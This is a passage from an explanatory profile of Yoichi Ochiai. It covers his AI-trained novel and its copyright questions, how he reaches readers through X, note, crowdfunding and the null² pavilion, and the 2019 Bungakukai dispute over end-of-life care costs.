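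The rule may also weaken his claim to copyright in the novel. Japanese copyright law protects the creative expression of thoughts or feelings, and a person generally has to contribute something creative to AI output for it to qualify. By refusing to edit, Ochiai gave up the easiest way to show such a contribution. He would have to rely on his choice of data and drafts, which would be harder to argue.

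Even the literal claim could be wrong, because models sometimes repeat stretches of their training text, especially text that appears in it many times. If a phrase in the novel was copied whole from a 2009 email, Ochiai did write those characters, though not for this book. Only he can search the 350 million characters for matches.

Outsiders also can't confirm that he kept to the rule, or compare the flat drafts with the later ones. No independent review of the novel has been confirmed, so the claim that the prose became good in July still rests on his own judgment. A long-time reader of his essays would be the most useful reviewer, because they could say whether the book sounds like him or like the parody he was trying to avoid.

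The method also suits some people much better than others. Ochiai had two decades of messages and diaries, most of them from before chatbots could write for him. He told Real Sound that individuality doesn't come through unless a life has some flavour to it. In March, a month into training a model on himself, he had asked Tang how young people could form a style on an internet full of distilled personalities. Tang said that each person's curiosity, way of collaborating and care for the common good would set them apart. Ochiai replied that defining a person by a fingerprint or a vector (a list of numbers) was his "old perspective", and that relationships would matter more.

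## How the direct channel shapes his readership and the disputes around him

Anyone can follow Ochiai on X for free. People who want to pay can buy his magazine or books, attend his exhibitions, or donate to his research. It is much easier to find out what he offers than who takes it up.

### From a free post to a donation

Free posts on X lead some of his followers to the paid essays on note. His show Weekly Ochiai, which has run on the business news service NewsPicks since 2017 and has more than 300 episodes, also reaches people who watch for the guest. Guests can disagree with him during the show, as Tang did about whether people should try to keep up with AI, while subscribers to his note magazine have to wait until an essay is finished.

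His books and exhibitions reach other audiences, and some of his readers have probably never seen his X account. On his website, Ochiai advertises a book about raising children so that the things they love become lifelong strengths, which a parent could buy without having heard of digital nature. The same page announces a 2024 solo exhibition in Tokyo called "Divine Duality: Sushi, Null, and the Eel Dragon in Edo's Cyclical Time and Space", which sounds like an event for people who already enjoy his private vocabulary.

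Crowdfunding is the most demanding form of support, because supporters give money for research that may not benefit them personally. The website of the Digital Nature Group, Ochiai's laboratory at Tsukuba, lists a Yahoo! News article of 4 July 2023 headlined "Can crowdfunding save universities?" The rest of the headline describes his attempt as spreading to national universities outside the big cities. The amount he raised and the number of supporters are unconfirmed.

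Those universities had good reason to be interested, because the government's basic grants to national universities fell by more than a tenth between 2004 and 2023. But a campaign usually lasts only a few weeks, so it helps to have an audience before it starts. Ochiai can announce a campaign to people who already read him every day, while a soil chemist at a regional university has to find an audience first, perhaps among former students and local farmers.

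Crowdfunding also works better for research that donors can easily picture. The laboratory's press list includes two examples, though it is unconfirmed whether donations paid for either: a February 2026 BBC report covers touch technology that gives deaf runners a fair start, and a 2025 report covers kickboxing for visually impaired people, with LEDs in the gloves. It is harder to raise money for a doctoral student's salary over three years, or for a study that may find nothing.

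Subscribers pay for essays that other people can't read, while donors may be paying for something that everybody can use. In October 2025, for example, the University of Tsukuba released the code for the 3D avatars in null², and anyone can now inspect it.

### Who follows him, and why

There is no confirmed survey of Ochiai's readers, so their ages, jobs and reasons for following him are mostly guesswork. The best evidence shows how they could have come across him.

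Ochiai can't owe his whole following to note and X, because editors, broadcasters and event organisers were already introducing him to their own audiences in 2015. The Digital Nature Group's *MEDIA PRESENTATION* page lists at least six appearances between 26 March and 20 April that year, just before he started work at Tsukuba. They include a radio programme with the former hurdler Dai Tamesue, an interview with the technology site Gizmodo and a talk called "The Century of Magic and Education". His book *The Century of Magic* followed that November.

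null² brought him a far larger public. There were about thirty applicants for every place inside, and some ten million people came to the area around the pavilion during the Expo. But these figures measure interest in a building at a popular event. Somebody who queued to see a moving mirror hasn't necessarily read an essay by the man who designed it, or wanted to.

ochyai, a page on the note-sharing site Scrapbox, offers a little evidence about what attracts his readers. It collects statements attributed to him in English. Most are advice about how to live, such as to take a position, be fair, make money and find value in things that take time. Almost none concern ultrasound or Buddhism. Whoever compiled the page evidently valued him as a source of encouragement. One person's selection can't establish what attracts thousands of subscribers, but it is consistent with his selling a book on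 bringing up children.

He also says there that he doesn't want to be "an influencer who craves admiration", or a writer who only writes books. He describes his jobs as parts of himself, each suited to a different purpose, and says he would carry on making art and doing research if he were left alone in the world. That may well be sincere, but he also uses crowdfunding, so some of his work now depends on people continuing to find him interesting.

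The payment system probably also affects the feedback he gets. People who dislike his essays tend to cancel or never subscribe, so paying readers are likely to be friendlier than the public. On X he also hears from people who have seen one sentence and hated it. He could easily conclude that people object only because they haven't read his essays. Sometimes that would be true, but a critic who has read only one sentence may still be right about that sentence.

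### The Bungakukai conversation

The best-known dispute about Ochiai's views began in print. The January 2019 issue of *Bungakukai*, which went on sale in December 2018, carried a conversation between him and Noritoshi Furuichi, a sociologist and television commentator. They discussed, among other things, how Japan could afford health care for its ageing population.

In the usual account of the exchange, Furuichi said that the last month of life was especially expensive and suggested asking old people to give up life-prolonging treatment in that month. Ochiai suggested that public health insurance could stop covering such treatment. The exact wording is unconfirmed, and it matters because it could show whether they were proposing policies or only thinking aloud, which would commit them to less.

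The two suggestions differ a good deal. A patient can refuse a request, but if insurance stops paying, only patients with savings can still choose to buy the treatment.

Doctors and writers were among those who objected, though it is unconfirmed who made which argument. One objection was that the two men had the costs wrong. Fukawa and Gunji (1994) found in *Medical Expenditures of the Elderly in the Final Months of Life* that elderly people in Japan who died between March 1991 and February 1992 accounted for about 11 per cent of all medical spending on the elderly. Most of the money went on hospital stays, and the hospital share grew as death approached.

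So dying in hospital was expensive, but these patients accounted for only 11 per cent of the bill. The possible saving is smaller, because the 11 per cent covers more than the last month and includes treatment that doctors hoped would work. If a third of it was spent in the last month, and half of that went on treatment that only delayed death, ending that treatment would save less than 2 per cent. Those two fractions are invented, and the data were already more than 25 years old when Ochiai and Furuichi spoke, but the saving would have to be many times larger to rescue the health budget.

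A second difficulty is that nobody knows which month is a patient's last until it is over. Suppose a hundred frail patients arrive in hospital with severe pneumonia, and forty of them will die within a month. An insurance rule has to apply on the day of treatment, when all hundred look much alike and nobody can yet pick out the forty. It would therefore either deny care to some of the sixty who would have recovered or pay for most of the forty anyway.

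Critics had a moral objection that doesn't depend on the figures. They heard two healthy men in their early thirties discussing old people's lives as an expense. People who need a ventilator or a feeding tube for years have particular reason to worry, since a rule about "life-prolonging treatment" for the dying could easily be extended to them. They might also feel pressure to refuse care to spare their families or the taxpayer, even if the law left the decision to them.

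The other side also has a reasonable case. Every public insurer decides what not to cover, and money spent on one patient isn't available for another. Many people don't want to spend their last weeks attached to machines, and asking them early can spare them treatment they would have refused. If nobody may mention the cost in public, officials will still consider it, but less openly.

*Terminal Care Costs in Japan Using Linked Health and Long-Term Care Claims*, by Iwasaki, Ikegami and Chida, describes a payment that the health ministry had already introduced in 2006 for care homes that look after residents until they die. It was meant mainly to improve that care and reduce reliance on acute hospitals, and secondarily to hold down medical spending. The payment gives dying people another place to be cared for, whereas Ochiai's suggestion would have taken something away. It also shows that people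 can discuss the cost of dying without proposing to abandon anyone, which makes it harder to excuse the conversation's bluntness as necessary for raising the subject.

### Answering on note

Ochiai responded with an article on note. It is unconfirmed which of his statements, if any, he corrected in it and which he defended. A full answer would have addressed whether he had been wrong about the cost of the last month and whether he still wanted insurance to stop covering the treatment. He could have conceded the error about cost and still opposed coverage on other grounds.

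*Bungakukai* is a monthly, so a reply there would have had to wait for a later issue and fit the space the editors gave it. On note he could publish a reply of any length as soon as he finished writing it, and post the link on X while people were still arguing. He could also correct any factual mistakes he had made before they spread much further.

A reply on note reaches Ochiai's own followers first. Someone who saw an angry post quoting two lines of the conversation may never see the article and has little reason to look for it. He also publishes there without an editor, who might have cut a good paragraph but might also have asked where his figure for the last month came from.

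The suggestions first appeared in a literary magazine with professional editors, where the two men had pages to explain themselves, so the original offence can't be blamed on short posts or the lack of an editor. People later shared short extracts on X, and most of them hadn't bought the magazine. A reader who saw Ochiai's suggestion this way would have missed any qualifications around it, though a proposal to withdraw insurance can look just as bad in the full text.

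The price of the magazine also made it harder to judge who was quoting fairly. But a sceptical reader could buy that one issue or find it in a library, and the printed text would not have changed. Libraries don't stock his paid essays, so if he answered critics only behind the paywall, they would have to pay him to read his replies.

### What he expects of critics

On the *ochyai* page, Ochiai urges readers to do work that people will value in ten years and to "drive away critics who will not take a position". In another passage he writes, "Do not become a critic; create things before taking a position."

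This is sound enough advice for a young artist, because people who only judge others' work may never find out how hard it is to make any, but it is a poor test in debates about public policy. A doctor who says that nobody can identify the last month of life has taken a position, and Ochiai owes her an answer even if she hasn't built an alternative insurance system. His own advice to "be fair" supports the same conclusion.

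These remarks have lost their context too. The page gives no dates or original sources, so they could come from X, note, a book or elsewhere, and readers cannot tell whether he had a particular critic in mind. One passage opens by mentioning Coming-of-Age Day, the January holiday for people who have reached adulthood. He evidently wrote it for new adults that day, but on the page it reads like a rule for everybody.

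In the same passage, Ochiai recommends making a statement and treating it as propaganda to motivate yourself to create things. If he follows this advice, some of his boldest sentences may be meant mainly to get himself to work. Regular readers may recognise this, but new readers will take those sentences as forecasts or proposals, which is reasonable if he hasn't told them otherwise.

Neither established news outlets nor the posts themselves confirm any later dispute over his posts about generative AI or null². Anyone criticising the pavilion would have more to examine than critics of his paid essays do, because he has published a paper on its design, the avatar code is open and millions of people saw the outside.
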